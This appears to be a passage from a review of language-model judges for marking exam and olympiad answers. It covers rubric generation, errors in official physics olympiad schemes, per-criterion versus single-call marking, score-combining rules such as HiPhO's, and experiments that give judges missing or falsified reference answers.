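| European 2024 | 30 | 2 | – | 28 |
| Nordic-Baltic 2025 | 72 | 4.5 | 24 | 43.5 |
| Nordic-Baltic 2024 | 72 | – | 22 | 50 |
| Pan Pearl River Delta 2024 | 100 | 2 | – | 98 |

Most of the losses are small, but the Nordic-Baltic papers lose nearly a third of their marks or more. Yu and colleagues kept the human gold-medal threshold for these papers and gave models no marks for the excluded items. In 2025 the threshold was 28.6 marks, 40% of those available to a student and 66% of those available to a model.

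Huang and Lin kept the drawing questions and had models describe the drawings in words. Huang asked for a mathematically precise description and awarded the marks if a student could reconstruct the intended figure from it without ambiguity. This preserves the full mark total but changes the task slightly, because the model has to state the shape of a curve that a student could sketch roughly.

### Rubrics written by models

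If there is an official solution but no marking scheme, a language model can write the criteria. Zahradník and Šuppa (2025) did this in *Trojsten Benchmark* for 1,108 problems from Slovak high school competitions in mathematics, physics and programming. They gave GPT-4 each reference solution and asked for a ten-point rubric containing every detail needed to judge a student's work, including equations and numerical results. GPT-4 then marked answers with the rubrics it had written.

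One of these rubrics, for a problem about boxes of T-shirts, has ten steps worth one point each. Defining three variables earns as much as reaching the final conclusion, that the total is a multiple of 31. A student who used a shorter method could lose several points without making any mistake. Similarly, a geometry solution that GPT-4 called "correct and well explained" received 7 out of 10, partly because it didn't use a theorem from a second, more advanced method in the reference solution.

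The people who checked this work were five university students with experience of marking the competitions. They rated 60 rubrics, and their average agreement with them was 3.98 on a five-point scale. They also found specific faults:

- 45.2% of rubrics had minor errors, such as equations copied incorrectly.
- 9.7% expected the student to include every method in the reference solution.
- 6.5% gave no credit for correct alternatives.
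- 6.5% were so broad that incomplete or incorrect solutions could score highly.

The same markers also graded about 120 model-written solutions, first by the rubric and then by their own judgement. GPT-4's marks, out of 10, differed from the markers' by an average of 1.05 when the markers used the rubric and 1.87 when they didn't. The two sets of human marks must therefore have differed by at least 0.8 on average. Some of that gap is ordinary inconsistency, since the markers agreed only moderately among themselves, but some probably comes from the rubrics, and using a better judge than GPT-4 would not remove that part.

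*EduMARS* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method, which gives the model extra information about how teachers mark. It was developed for handwritten answers by Chinese students in mock university entrance exams. A model first extracts the key points from the question and standard answer, then searches an expert-written database of common errors and their penalties. For a block on a conveyor belt, for example, one entry lists the possible error of treating friction as resisting the motion and recommends no marks for that step. The model uses up to ten such entries to write a rubric. The search doesn't use the student's answer, so a student's mistakes can't influence the standard.

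Zhao and colleagues print a teacher's rubric and a generated one for the same 14-mark problem, about two objects on a turntable. Both have nine steps and give the three parts 3, 5 and 6 marks, but they divide the marks differently within the parts. In the first part, the teacher's rubric gives one mark for recognising that friction on the outer object has reached its maximum, one for the equation and one for the solution. The generated rubric gives two marks for the recognition and one for the equation and solution together. A student who wrote the equation and solved it, without explaining why it applied, would get two marks from the teacher's rubric and one from the generated rubric.

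Across the whole set, GPT-4o rated the generated rubrics against expert ones at between 4.65 and 4.95 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and completeness. Human ratings of 100 rubrics correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.85. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the relevant database entries with random ones, the ratings fell to between 2.65 and 3.45. This drop shows how much damage irrelevant advice can do, but not how much the relevant entries help, because there was no comparison with rubrics written from the standard answer alone.

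These ratings are also no evidence that the Chinese rubrics are better than the Slovak ones, because the raters, questions and scales all differed, and Zhao and colleagues used much newer models.

### Errors in the official documents

A common check on a rubric is to have the judge mark the official solutions, which should get nearly full marks. They averaged 9.6 out of 10 in the Slovak benchmark and 99% of full marks in Lin's experiment. But official documents can be wrong too, and this check won't reveal it, because a wrong official solution would still match the rubric made from it.

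Huang instead had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview review the IPhO 2025 theory questions and solutions, then checked its findings. There were three errors.

The first is in a question about a galaxy with nearly all its mass in a central bulge. Candidates read a point from a curve of orbital speed v against distance r and calculate the mass of the bulge as M = v²r/G, where G is the gravitational constant. Any point outside the bulge should give the same mass, so v should fall in proportion to 1/√r, but the printed curve falls faster. If the curve were correct, the mass within a given distance of the centre would shrink as the distance grew, which would require negative mass.

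The scheme gives 0.1 points for a mass of about 9 × 10⁸ Suns, with a tolerance of 25%. A candidate who chooses a point near the peak and reads it exactly gets a mass above the permitted range, so a judge following the scheme would withhold the 0.1 points. Huang kept the question but changed the scheme to accept any point beyond the peak, provided the mass is within 25% of the value given by an exact reading at that point.

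The second error is a contradiction between two figures. One shows an emitter closer to the centre of the galaxy than the Sun is. The official solution correctly derives its velocity away from the Sun as

v = v☉(R☉/R − 1) sin ℓ

where v☉ is the Sun's orbital speed, R☉ and R are the distances of the Sun and the emitter from the centre, and ℓ is an angle of 30°. Since R is smaller than R☉, the velocity is positive. The emitter is moving away, and its signal should arrive at a lower frequency. But in the graph of the signal, all three peaks are at higher frequencies, as if the emitter were approaching.

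Huang reversed the graph's axis, from f − f₀ to f₀ − f, and changed the scheme's conversion to v = −cΔf/f₀. The published conversion presumably has no minus sign. If so, a model that applied the physics correctly to the original graph would get three negative velocities, which the judge would mark wrong because the scheme lists positive ones, while a model that overlooked the sign would get the credit. Correcting the scheme alone wouldn't solve this, because the model under test also needs the corrected graph.

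The third error is a miscalculation in the formula for a length h. The scheme starts correctly with h = 2σ/(ρv²), where σ is surface tension, ρ is density and v is a speed, but goes wrong when it substitutes for v:

Printed: h = (3t²/2a⁴) √(σ³/(ρ³g))

Correct: h = 3σ²t²/(2a⁴ρ²g)

Here t is a time, a is a length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Checking the units exposes the mistake, because the printed expression has no units and h is a length. The next line of the scheme still gives the right numerical value, calculated from the correct formula. A judge that worked line by line could reject a model's correct formula and then accept the number calculated from it. HiPhO gives full marks for a correct final answer, which might hide the problem. Huang left the documents unchanged and used the correct formula when marking by hand.

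Huang also found a scheme that rewards work the question doesn't ask for. One sub-question, worth 0.9 points, asks for orbital speed at every distance under an alternative theory of gravity. The scheme gives 0.2 of those points for describing what happens at very small and very large distances. Huang gave full marks to some solutions that had the correct general formula but not these two limits. A judge using the published criteria would probably deduct up to 0.2.

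Huang found no mention of the three errors in earlier evaluations that used the 2025 paper, including HiPhO, so their scores are probably based on uncorrected documents. The amounts are small but could affect rankings, since the top two models in HiPhO's results for that paper were only 0.4 points apart.

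## How the judge awards and adds up marks

An evaluator with a sound rubric must still decide how much marking the judge should do at once. The judge can return a single total, mark every criterion in one reply, or mark each criterion in a separate request (a "call"). Some evaluators also check the final answer by itself and give full marks if it is correct. The same answer can get full marks under one procedure and none under another.

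### Marking in a single call

The simplest prompts ask for a single overall mark. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) has an example for economics questions in the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving exam in New South Wales. The judge receives the syllabus, descriptions of the performance bands, the question, the answer, the maximum mark and some marked examples. It must use the question's verbs to identify which learning outcomes are being tested, mark the answer against them, and return the mark with a short justification.

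In *PACE* (2026), the judge, GPT-6 Astra, marks attempts to prove mathematical conjectures with a whole number from 0 to 7. The scheme has rules for full credit, partial progress, major errors and zero credit. The judge also has to cite the passages behind its mark, state the strongest result the attempt establishes and name the main gap. It lists what the attempt covers, but only to support an overall judgement, not to add up the entries. Examiners using a levels-based scheme choose the best-fitting level in much the same way.

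A judge can also apply a points-based scheme in one call. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) includes a prompt in which the judge writes a reason and then a score for each criterion, and ends with a summary of the points earned and available. Anyone who disputes the total can then find the criterion responsible. Writing the reason first also lets it influence the score, since a model writes its reply from beginning to end.

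A long rubric can be too much for a judge to apply reliably in a single call. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024), in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 mark the scripts of 252 engineering students at ETH Zurich, which teaching assistants had also marked. GPT-4 often made bookkeeping errors when it applied a fine-grained rubric to a whole problem. Marking one part of a problem at a time was more reliable but tended to miss nuances. The prompt in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024) is meant to prevent such errors by covering only one part and telling the judge to go through every row of the rubric. Current models probably make bookkeeping errors less often than GPT-4 did.

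### One call per criterion

For HiPhO, the physics olympiad benchmark, Yu and colleagues send the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the problem, the whole solution and a single criterion. The judge must reply with only a number. A program calls the judge for each criterion, so it can't skip any, but it also gives no reasons for anyone to check.

Marking each quality in a separate call may keep the judge's opinion of one quality from affecting its mark for another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect, known as "halo", in essay scoring. When the judge marked all the qualities in one call, a common impression influenced its marks. Using a separate call for each quality halved the effect. This result was exploratory, and it is still unclear whether judges show more halo than trained human markers.

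However, separate calls lose the links between criteria, so the judge could credit the same sentence under two of them. Splitting a rubric further also doesn't always improve the marking. Nagl describes a comparison on 205 students' scripts from four US law school finals, in which GPT-5 followed the professors' grades more closely with their rubrics than with a bare prompt. Asking it to score every element of the rubric didn't improve the match further. Including detailed criteria in the prompt apparently improved the grading even when the judge returned only a total.

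Nagl finds that yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion agree better with experts than finer scales do, though partly because they discard information. Most M1 and A1 marks are already yes-or-no decisions. Yu and colleagues' prompt allows a reply of 0.5, which may lead the judge to split marks that an examiner might have to award whole.

### What more elaborate methods gain and cost

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five marking methods at RAND, a US research organisation:

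- In the single-rubric method, the judge receives the rubric, question and answer in one call and returns a score.
- In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric with more explicit rules and examples.
- In the list-of-items method, the judge gives 0 or 1 for each listed item in a separate call, and the method adds up the results.
- In criteria decomposition, a model turns a descriptive rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an optimisation program sets their weights.
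- In prompt optimisation, a software framework called DSPy repeatedly revises the instructions to reduce the marking error.

The last two methods need marked answers for tuning. Dev and colleagues generated these with a model to avoid using up the scarce expert-marked answers.

They tested the methods on four sets of expert-marked work: 235 persuasive essays by US school students, 48 biology answers by the model Mistral-7B, 70 records of models trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, and several hundred model replies to harmful requests. None of the sets came from an official examination, but the essay rubric was a six-level scale from the SAT, the US college admissions test. The table shows the MAE for GPT-4.1, one of five judges, as a fraction of the scale.

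| Work marked | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Separate items or criteria | Prompt optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students' essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 (decomposition) | 0.202 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 (list) | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 (list) | 0.188 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 (decomposition) | 0.469 |

The single rubric was the best method or close to it throughout. Dev and colleagues' headline result is that it reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this is relative to weaker judge models that also used the single-rubric prompt. The reduction therefore shows the benefit of a better judge. The evidence about methods comes from comparing them using the same judge, as in the table.

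Smaller judges did benefit from marking each item separately on the biology answers, where the rubrics listed between 1 and 22 items. The error fell from 0.263 to 0.155 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 0.175 to 0.148 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.152 to 0.136 for GPT-4.1 mini. It rose slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. With only 48 answers, the uncertainty is large, and the ranges just overlap even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which improved the most.

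Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric with every judge, but this is weak evidence about official points-based schemes, where the examining body has already chosen the criteria and their marks. In Dev and colleagues' test, a model generated the criteria and a program fitted the weights to 85 artificial essays. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the error was 0.090 on the artificial essays and 0.142 on the real ones, which suggests that the artificial essays were easier to mark or that the weights were fitted too closely to them.

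Prompt optimisation probably had the same problem. On the DNA orders, four of the five judges had exactly the same error, 0.188, after optimisation. Four different models are unlikely to have identical errors if they mark carefully, so the new prompt may have led them all to give nearly everything the same score.

Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, because they cost more and their replies vary. Such models would probably gain even less from separate items than GPT-4.1 did. Cost is a weaker argument for the single call, because marking 47 essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $0.19, and even 20 calls per essay would cost about $4 at that rate. One non-expert human marker cost $300 for the same number of essays.

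### The larger of two scores

HiPhO combines a check of the final answer with marking by criterion. Yu and colleagues' procedure has six steps:

1. The tested model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answers in boxes, in the order of the questions and without units.
2. A program extracts the boxed answers and compares them with the official ones, using rules for numbers and algebraic expressions.
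3. If the program finds no match, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether the answers are equivalent. It should accept 4.65 for 256/55, for example.
4. In separate calls, the same judge gives the solution a score on each criterion, and a program adds up the scores.
5. If the scheme has several official solutions, the judge marks the answer against each one and the program keeps the highest total.
6. The final mark is the larger of the answer score and the step score.

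A five-mark question illustrates the last step. A ball falls 20 m from rest, with g = 10 m/s², and the candidate has to find its impact speed and the time it takes to fall. The correct answers are v = √(2gh) = 20 m/s and t = v/g = 2 s.

Answer A correctly finds v² = 400 but takes the square root as 40, then divides by 10 and gives the time as 4 s. Answer B states that a ball falling h metres lands at "h per second", which gives 20 m/s, and that the time is h/g, which gives 2 s. Both of Answer B's numbers are right, but its physics is wrong. Its formula for time, h/g, has units of seconds squared.

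| Mark | Requirement | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | Uses v² = 2gh | 1 | 0 |
| M1 | Substitutes to get v² = 400 | 1 | 0 |
| A1 | v = 20 m/s, after a correct method | 0 | 0 |
| M1 | Uses t = v/g | 1 | 0 |
| A1 | t = 2 s, or correct from their v | 1 | 0 |
| | Step score | 4 | 0 |
| | Answer score | 0 | 5 |
| | Larger of the two | 4 | 5 |

Answer A gets 4 out of 5 because the scheme allows for follow-on errors, and 4 s is the correct time for an impact speed of 40 m/s. Without the allowance it would get 3. Answer B gets nothing for its steps, but the larger-of-two rule gives it full marks, so it scores higher than Answer A, where the candidate understood the problem and made one slip.

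Answer B is right by luck, because its formulas give the correct values only when h is numerically equal to 2g. For a fall of 45 m, the correct answers are 30 m/s and 3 s, but Answer B's method would give 45 m/s and 4.5 s. If the question asked for a formula in terms of g and h, the answer check would reject v = h. About 45% of the sub-questions in HiPhO ask for an expression and 27% for a number, so this kind of accident is less likely on many of them. A model could still remember or guess the correct formula and give a faulty derivation for it.

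### Whether a correct answer should earn full marks

Yu and colleagues justify the rule by citing "human grading conventions", under which examiners give full credit for a correct final answer and partial credit for correct steps towards a wrong one. AQA's general rule for correct answers partly supports them, but it is narrower. In the question about counting in 60s, a candidate lost two of the four marks for faulty working despite a correct final answer. An examiner can be generous when a candidate shows no working, but Yu and colleagues tell the tested models to write out their full reasoning, so any errors are visible.

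Huang objects that the rule inflates scores whenever a model reaches a correct answer by incorrect reasoning, and cites *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of model-written solutions with their errors marked, as evidence that this happens often in mathematics. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 18.8% in the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% in two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH respectively.

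These figures make the objection plausible for olympiad physics, but they don't measure how much the rule inflates HiPhO's scores, because the solutions were in mathematics and came from models of 2024 or earlier. A solution with a wrong step also doesn't have to lose all its marks, as Answer A shows. To measure the inflation, an evaluator would need the step scores for solutions with correct answers and an expert's view of whether the missing marks were deserved.

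Dropping the answer check would create the opposite problem, because a judge can wrongly refuse marks for steps. Huang found that essentially correct solutions sometimes skip minor steps in the official scheme, even when the prompt asks for as much detail as possible. When marking by hand, Huang did not penalise gaps that an expert could easily fill, and gave full marks to solutions by a very different method if an expert could verify them without filling any gaps. A judge that checks each criterion literally would often be harsher, and the answer check protects candidates against that.

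Huang also doubts that models can mark intermediate steps accurately, citing another group's work on difficult mathematics and Yu and colleagues' own comparison with a human expert. If Huang is right, evaluators can't fix the problem by using the step score alone. A rule closer to AQA's would give full marks for a correct answer unless the judge found an actual error in the working, and would send doubtful cases to a person. Answer B would then lose its marks, while a solution that skipped an obvious line would keep them. This rule still depends on the judge recognising errors, but the judge no longer has to find every step listed in the official solution.

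Taking the highest mark from several official solutions can also inflate scores. Suppose an answer deserves 3 marks under either of two solutions, and the judge is equally likely to give it 2 or 4 each time. If the errors are independent, the higher of the two marks will be 4 three times out of four, so the answer will average 3.5 marks instead of 3. The evaluator can reduce this bias by averaging several markings under each solution before choosing the highest.

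An evaluator's marking rule should match the examination's. The regulation in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) requires Thai bar examiners to consider the final answer and the supporting reasons together, so giving full marks for a correct conclusion alone would contradict it.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

After the judge decides on each criterion, a program should calculate the total. Nagl points out that language models make mistakes in addition, citing Kortemeyer and colleagues' thermodynamics exam as part of the evidence. Current models add far more reliably, but a program gives the same total every time. It can also reject a mark above the maximum and detect a missing criterion. If the evaluator later corrects the value of a criterion, the program can recalculate every score without new marking.

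Another reason to convert marks into grades in code is that grade boundaries can depend on every student's total. The nominal pass mark in the thermodynamics exam was 26 out of 65, but the course staff could adjust the boundaries slightly to fall in gaps between students' totals. A judge given only one script can't locate those gaps. Nagl explains that in German law exams the conversion is part of the examiner's own evaluation and must be the same for every script. The examiner should therefore set the conversion for a program to apply.

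*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) shows how to separate judgement from arithmetic. For some qualities, the judge labels each criterion "met", "partial", "omission" or "error", and a formula converts the labels into 1, 0.5, 0 or −0.5. With n criteria, each is worth 100/n points. One response had seven criteria, of which one was met, three were partly met and three were omitted:

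Score = (100/7) × (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) = 35.71

The formula also keeps the score between 0 and 100, so errors can't make it negative, and rounds it as the last step. An exam rubric would use the board's marks instead of equal weights. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of marking, lets evaluators define weighted criteria in code and read the score from the program's output.

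A program can also restore the links between criteria that separate calls lose. If the judge saw only the criterion "Award 1 pt if the answer gives v = 20 m/s", it would give Answer B that mark, and the same would happen for the time. Answer B would get 2 out of 5. To prevent this, let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the three method marks and a₁ and a₂ the two accuracy marks, each 0 or 1. The program then calculates

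Total = m₁ + m₂ + m₂a₁ + m₃ + m₃a₂

Answer B has no method marks, so it loses both accuracy marks and scores 0. Answer A gets 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4 if a₂ allows for the follow-on error. The program can also check the follow-on calculation if the judge reports the candidate's own speed, by confirming that 40 divided by 10 is 4, the time Answer A gave.

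## What the official answer and the criteria each contribute

Evaluators usually give the judge both the official answer and the criteria, so a good result doesn't show which of them the judge needed. Pollitt and colleagues rate a scheme with only a model answer as the weakest kind, so they would expect the criteria to matter most. Researchers have since tested this on language models by removing or changing parts of a scheme and having the same judges mark the same answers again.

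### Removing the criteria, then the answer

Lin used two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before replying). These six versions answered the 24 Taiwanese questions and also judged the answers. Lin had no human marks for comparison, so added two artificial scripts to set the ends of the scale. One was blank and got zero in all 432 markings. The other contained the official answers to the 16 questions that had them and got at least 90% of the marks in 285 of 288 markings. In each of the remaining three markings, the judge gave zero to an answer that it gave full marks both other times.

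These checks are worth making because judges can agree perfectly and all be wrong. But the checks are easy to pass, since a judge given the official answer only needs to recognise the same text. They don't show how well the judge marks a partly correct answer.

For the main test, Lin took the 12 questions with the most detailed schemes and compared one marking by each judge under three conditions. The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. With only the official answer, scores rose by just 0.016 of full marks, and the average gap between the highest and lowest judges widened slightly, from 0.122 to 0.145. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074.

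Only five of the 12 questions had answers that differed much in quality. Without the official answer, scores on a mathematics question and a civics question stayed as spread out as before, apparently because the judges could work out the correct answer themselves. On questions where the judges needed the official answer to know what was right, they gave good and bad answers much the same mark, and the spread shrank to about a third of its original size.

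Reasoning effort also mattered more without the rubric. With the full rubric, more effort changed the average mark a judge gave by at most 0.006. With neither the official answer nor the criteria, GPT-5.6 Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This may be because a judge without the official answer has to solve the question before marking it. Nagl cites a similar finding from other research, in which judges without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions they could answer themselves.

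Lin concludes that nearly all the benefit comes from the official answer, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The ICC shows that the judges still agreed with each other, but because no human marked the answers, it can't show whether they divided the marks as a Taiwanese examiner would. Criteria are most useful for dividing the marks on partly correct answers, and there can't have been many of those, because each model version averaged between 79% and 93% of full marks over the 24 questions. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so for them the second and third conditions were the same. The six essays on each question scored within 0.04 of each other under every condition.

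### Giving the judge a false answer

Yeadon and colleagues used 1,151 physics questions to test the effect of the official answer. Of these, 350 came from GCSE papers, 370 from A-level papers, which students in England take at about 18, and 431 from university textbooks. Most were worth one or two marks. GPT-3.5 wrote one answer to each question. Although it is an old model, it made enough mistakes to test whether the judges could find them. Three markers at Durham University marked every answer, and the majority decided the mark. On average the answers got 61.6% of the marks.

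The markers and judges had only a reference answer, not the full marking schemes with the rules for part marks that a GCSE examiner would use. The experiment therefore shows what an official answer adds compared with no guidance, but it doesn't test the criteria.

Five judges marked the answers without a solution to refer to, with the official solution, and with a deliberately false one. To make the false solutions, Yeadon and colleagues had a model alter each official solution, for example by changing a value by a factor of ten, reversing its sign or doubling the main number. The table shows the MAE as a fraction of the available marks and Spearman's correlation with the human marks. The committee's mark is the average of the five judges' marks.

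| Judge | Error: no solution | Error: official | Error: false | Spearman: no solution | Spearman: official | Spearman: false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 0.803 | 0.863 | 0.640 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 0.845 | 0.873 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.817 | 0.589 |
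| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.619 |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.772 |

The official solution reduced the committee's error by about a third. The average human marker was still closer to the majority mark, with an error of 0.051. However, this comparison favours the humans because each marker's own vote helped decide the majority.

Every judge did much worse with a false solution than with none. The judges could mark most of these questions reasonably well without a solution, yet they often followed the false one when it contradicted a correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues describe this as deference to the reference. The deference was far from complete, since a judge that gave zero to everything would have had an error of 0.616, about twice the committee's.

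Some of this deference probably came from the instructions, which were to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, though the judges could give credit for a clearly correct alternative method. The judges also had to return a mark without writing out reasoning, which gave them little chance to check the physics. A judge that works through the question first might detect more of the false solutions.

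The rank correlations fell less sharply, and Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones. It is hard to know how strongly the correlations support this, because there was only one answer to each question, so they compare answers to different questions. If the calculation used raw marks, a good answer to a four-mark question would outrank a good answer to a one-mark question whatever the judge thought of either.

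False solutions also distort the grading of correct answers the most. On the 652 answers that the human markers considered fully correct, the judges' errors were about 0.04 to 0.12 with no solution or the official one, and about 0.29 to 0.60 with the false one. For five questions worth several marks, all five judges gave zero to a correct answer with sound working. An error in an official answer would therefore lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, and could understate the difference between them.

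Evaluators could use the same comparison to look for errors like those Huang found in the physics olympiad documents. The judge would mark every answer twice, with and without the official solution, and evaluators would inspect the answers that scored zero only when the judge had the solution. Many of these would be wrong answers that the judge had failed to catch without it. But if several strong models' answers to the same question showed this pattern, the official solution would be worth checking for errors.

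### What an official answer doesn't settle

Yeadon and colleagues also looked at answers on which all five judges agreed and completely disagreed with the human markers. When the judges were given no solution, they gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans gave zero. With the official solution, they did so for only two.

One of the 13 questions asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28.0 m long, 8.5 m wide and 1.8 m deep. GPT-3.5 calculated the weight of the water, about 4.2 million newtons, which looks plausible until one sees the official answer of 28 million newtons. The official answer is higher because it includes the pressure of the atmosphere on the water's surface.

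The official solution did not help with the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. The judges unanimously gave no marks to nine fully correct answers without the solution and to 12 with it. These numbers are too small to show that the solution made things worse. Some of the rejected answers were reasonable estimates, some differed from the official figure only by rounding, and others explained the physics in different words. On a question about how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one, the judges marked GPT-3.5's answer of 9.361 yards wrong, although the official answer is 9.4.

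AQA's schemes prevent this kind of mistake by giving ranges, allowing "or equivalent" answers and listing acceptable wordings. They also set the minimum needed to earn a mark, which an example of a good answer can't do. In one of the two cases where the judges were still too generous, the question asked how to compare a hot-water bottle fairly with a heated seed pack. The official solution gave sample responses but didn't show how precise an answer had to be, and the judges accepted an answer that the human markers found too vague.

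In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) gave judges criteria that cover many such cases. Second-year computer engineering students wrote 1,200 answers to exam questions on Linux commands, where different commands often do the same job. Three instructors marked every answer. The criteria list the accepted solutions and common errors for each question, with a deduction for each error.

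All four judges agreed more closely with the instructors when they had these criteria. The ICC rose from 0.829 to 0.888 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 0.779 to 0.847 for GPT-5.2. This form of the ICC is unaffected by a constant difference in harshness. The judges also became more generous. GPT-5.2 gave full marks to 260 answers without the criteria and 381 with them, while the instructors gave full marks to 557 on average. Without the criteria, the judges may have rejected valid alternatives, as they did in the Durham experiment.

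This result is hard to compare with Lin's because it is unclear whether the judges had the correct answer in both conditions. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues say they gave the judges the correct answer only with the criteria, but their printed prompt for the condition without criteria includes it too. If the prompt is accurate, the criteria improved the marking even though the judges already had the correct answer. Otherwise, the correct answer could account for some or all of the improvement.

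### Criteria and weighting in law

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) offers a clearer comparison because it tested the criteria and the sample solution separately as well as together. In the study, 27 models graded German law students' case solutions on the 18-point scale. Sixteen scripts came from the Munich mock exam in public law that Strecker and colleagues had studied. The instructor who set that exam had graded them with the same criteria the models received.

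The other 71 scripts were take-home papers in criminal law, averaging more than 6,500 words. Research assistants graded them using the instructor's sample solution. A legal expert later wrote the criteria from the instructor's guidance, so the points may not match the weight the instructor intended for each issue.

The table shows QWK with the human grades for four of the models. The three conditions with criteria or a solution also included grading instructions, which the "neither" condition lacked. Comparing criteria with a solution is therefore cleaner than comparing either one with the "neither" condition.

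| Judge | Subject | Neither | Criteria | Sample solution | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Public law | 0.576 | 0.846 | 0.793 | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | Criminal law | 0.309 | 0.557 | 0.392 | 0.599 |
| GPT-5.1 | Public law | 0.596 | 0.399 | 0.470 | 0.361 |
| GPT-5.1 | Criminal law | 0.181 | 0.145 | 0.151 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | Public law | 0.356 | 0.685 | 0.621 | 0.873 |
| GPT-5.2 | Criminal law | 0.311 | 0.298 | 0.465 | 0.431 |
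| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public law | 0.568 | 0.860 | 0.676 | 0.884 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Criminal law | 0.161 | 0.475 | 0.430 | 0.565 |

GPT-5 improved more with the criteria than with the sample solution in both subjects, and did best when given the two together. The sample solutions were more detailed than the criteria and included notes to graders on how to treat mistakes. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that allocating points explicitly matters more than detail.

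Suppose a case raises two issues, and the criteria give 12 points for the first and 6 for the second. One student handles the first issue well and misses the second, and another does the reverse. A judge with only the sample solution might reasonably give both 9 points, since each covered one of the two issues. Under the criteria, their scores differ by 6 points, which on the German scale is the difference between a good grade and a modest one. As Nagl points out, a solution doesn't show which steps earn which points, which errors weigh most or how much students can do under exam conditions.

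The pattern is much less regular across the other models. The criteria produced a higher QWK than the sample solution for only 15 of the 27 models in public law and 16 in criminal law. Many of these models were poor judges under every condition, so the differences between their scores are mostly noise. That doesn't explain GPT-5.1, which was the best judge in public law with neither document but whose QWK fell from 0.596 to 0.361 with both. Having a standard to apply may have made it too harsh or too lenient. GPT-5.2 improved with either document in public law, but only with the solution in criminal law.

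The public-law figures are also uncertain because they come from only 16 scripts. GPT-5's best result, 0.911, equals the average agreement between the instructor and assistants who had his criteria, but a few different scripts could have changed either figure. In criminal law, even with both documents, GPT-5's grade was at least two points away from the human grade on 58% of scripts.

### How much detail helps

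Detailed criteria take time to write, and some evaluators have a model expand or replace them. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) compared human-written and model-generated guidance for a test based on a detective board game, in which players read the evidence in a case and answer questions such as how the victim died. The researchers wrote sample answers, and five people marked each from 0 to 3 according to how many elements of the game's official answer it correctly included.

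GPT-4.1 then marked the same answers five times, each time with the official answer. Three of these runs also included the human-written scheme and marked examples. The other two included guidance that GPT-4.1 had generated, partly from those examples.

| Guidance | Same mark as a human marker |
| --- | --- |
| Human-written scheme and examples | 86.5% |
| The same, in a different order | 85.2% |
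| The same, without the full solution to the case | 85.5% |
| Generated guidance | 86.8% |
| Generated guidance, written without the full solution | 87.4% |

Two human markers gave the same mark 88.6% of the time. Leelawat and Griffin chose the last version because it did best, but it beat the human-written scheme by only 0.9 percentage points, less than the 1.3-point difference made by changing the order of the prompt. The form of the guidance probably made little difference once the judge had an official answer and examples. The result doesn't show that a model can write good guidance without human help, because the generated versions drew on examples that people had already marked.

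More detailed criteria can cause problems if the judge has to report on each one. Yeadon and colleagues cite the ETH thermodynamics exam as evidence that finer criteria can make marking less accurate. In that study, Kortemeyer and colleagues divided the first problem, worth 15 points, into 22 criteria and asked GPT-4 for a mark on each. Many attempts failed because a mark was missing or above the maximum, and the researchers had to rerun them. Fewer attempts failed when GPT-4 had the sample solution and only had to give one mark for each of the problem's five parts.

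This comparison changed two things at once. The first version had detailed criteria and required 22 marks, while the second had a sample solution and required five. The failures seem to come from the number of marks GPT-4 had to track, not from the detail in the criteria.

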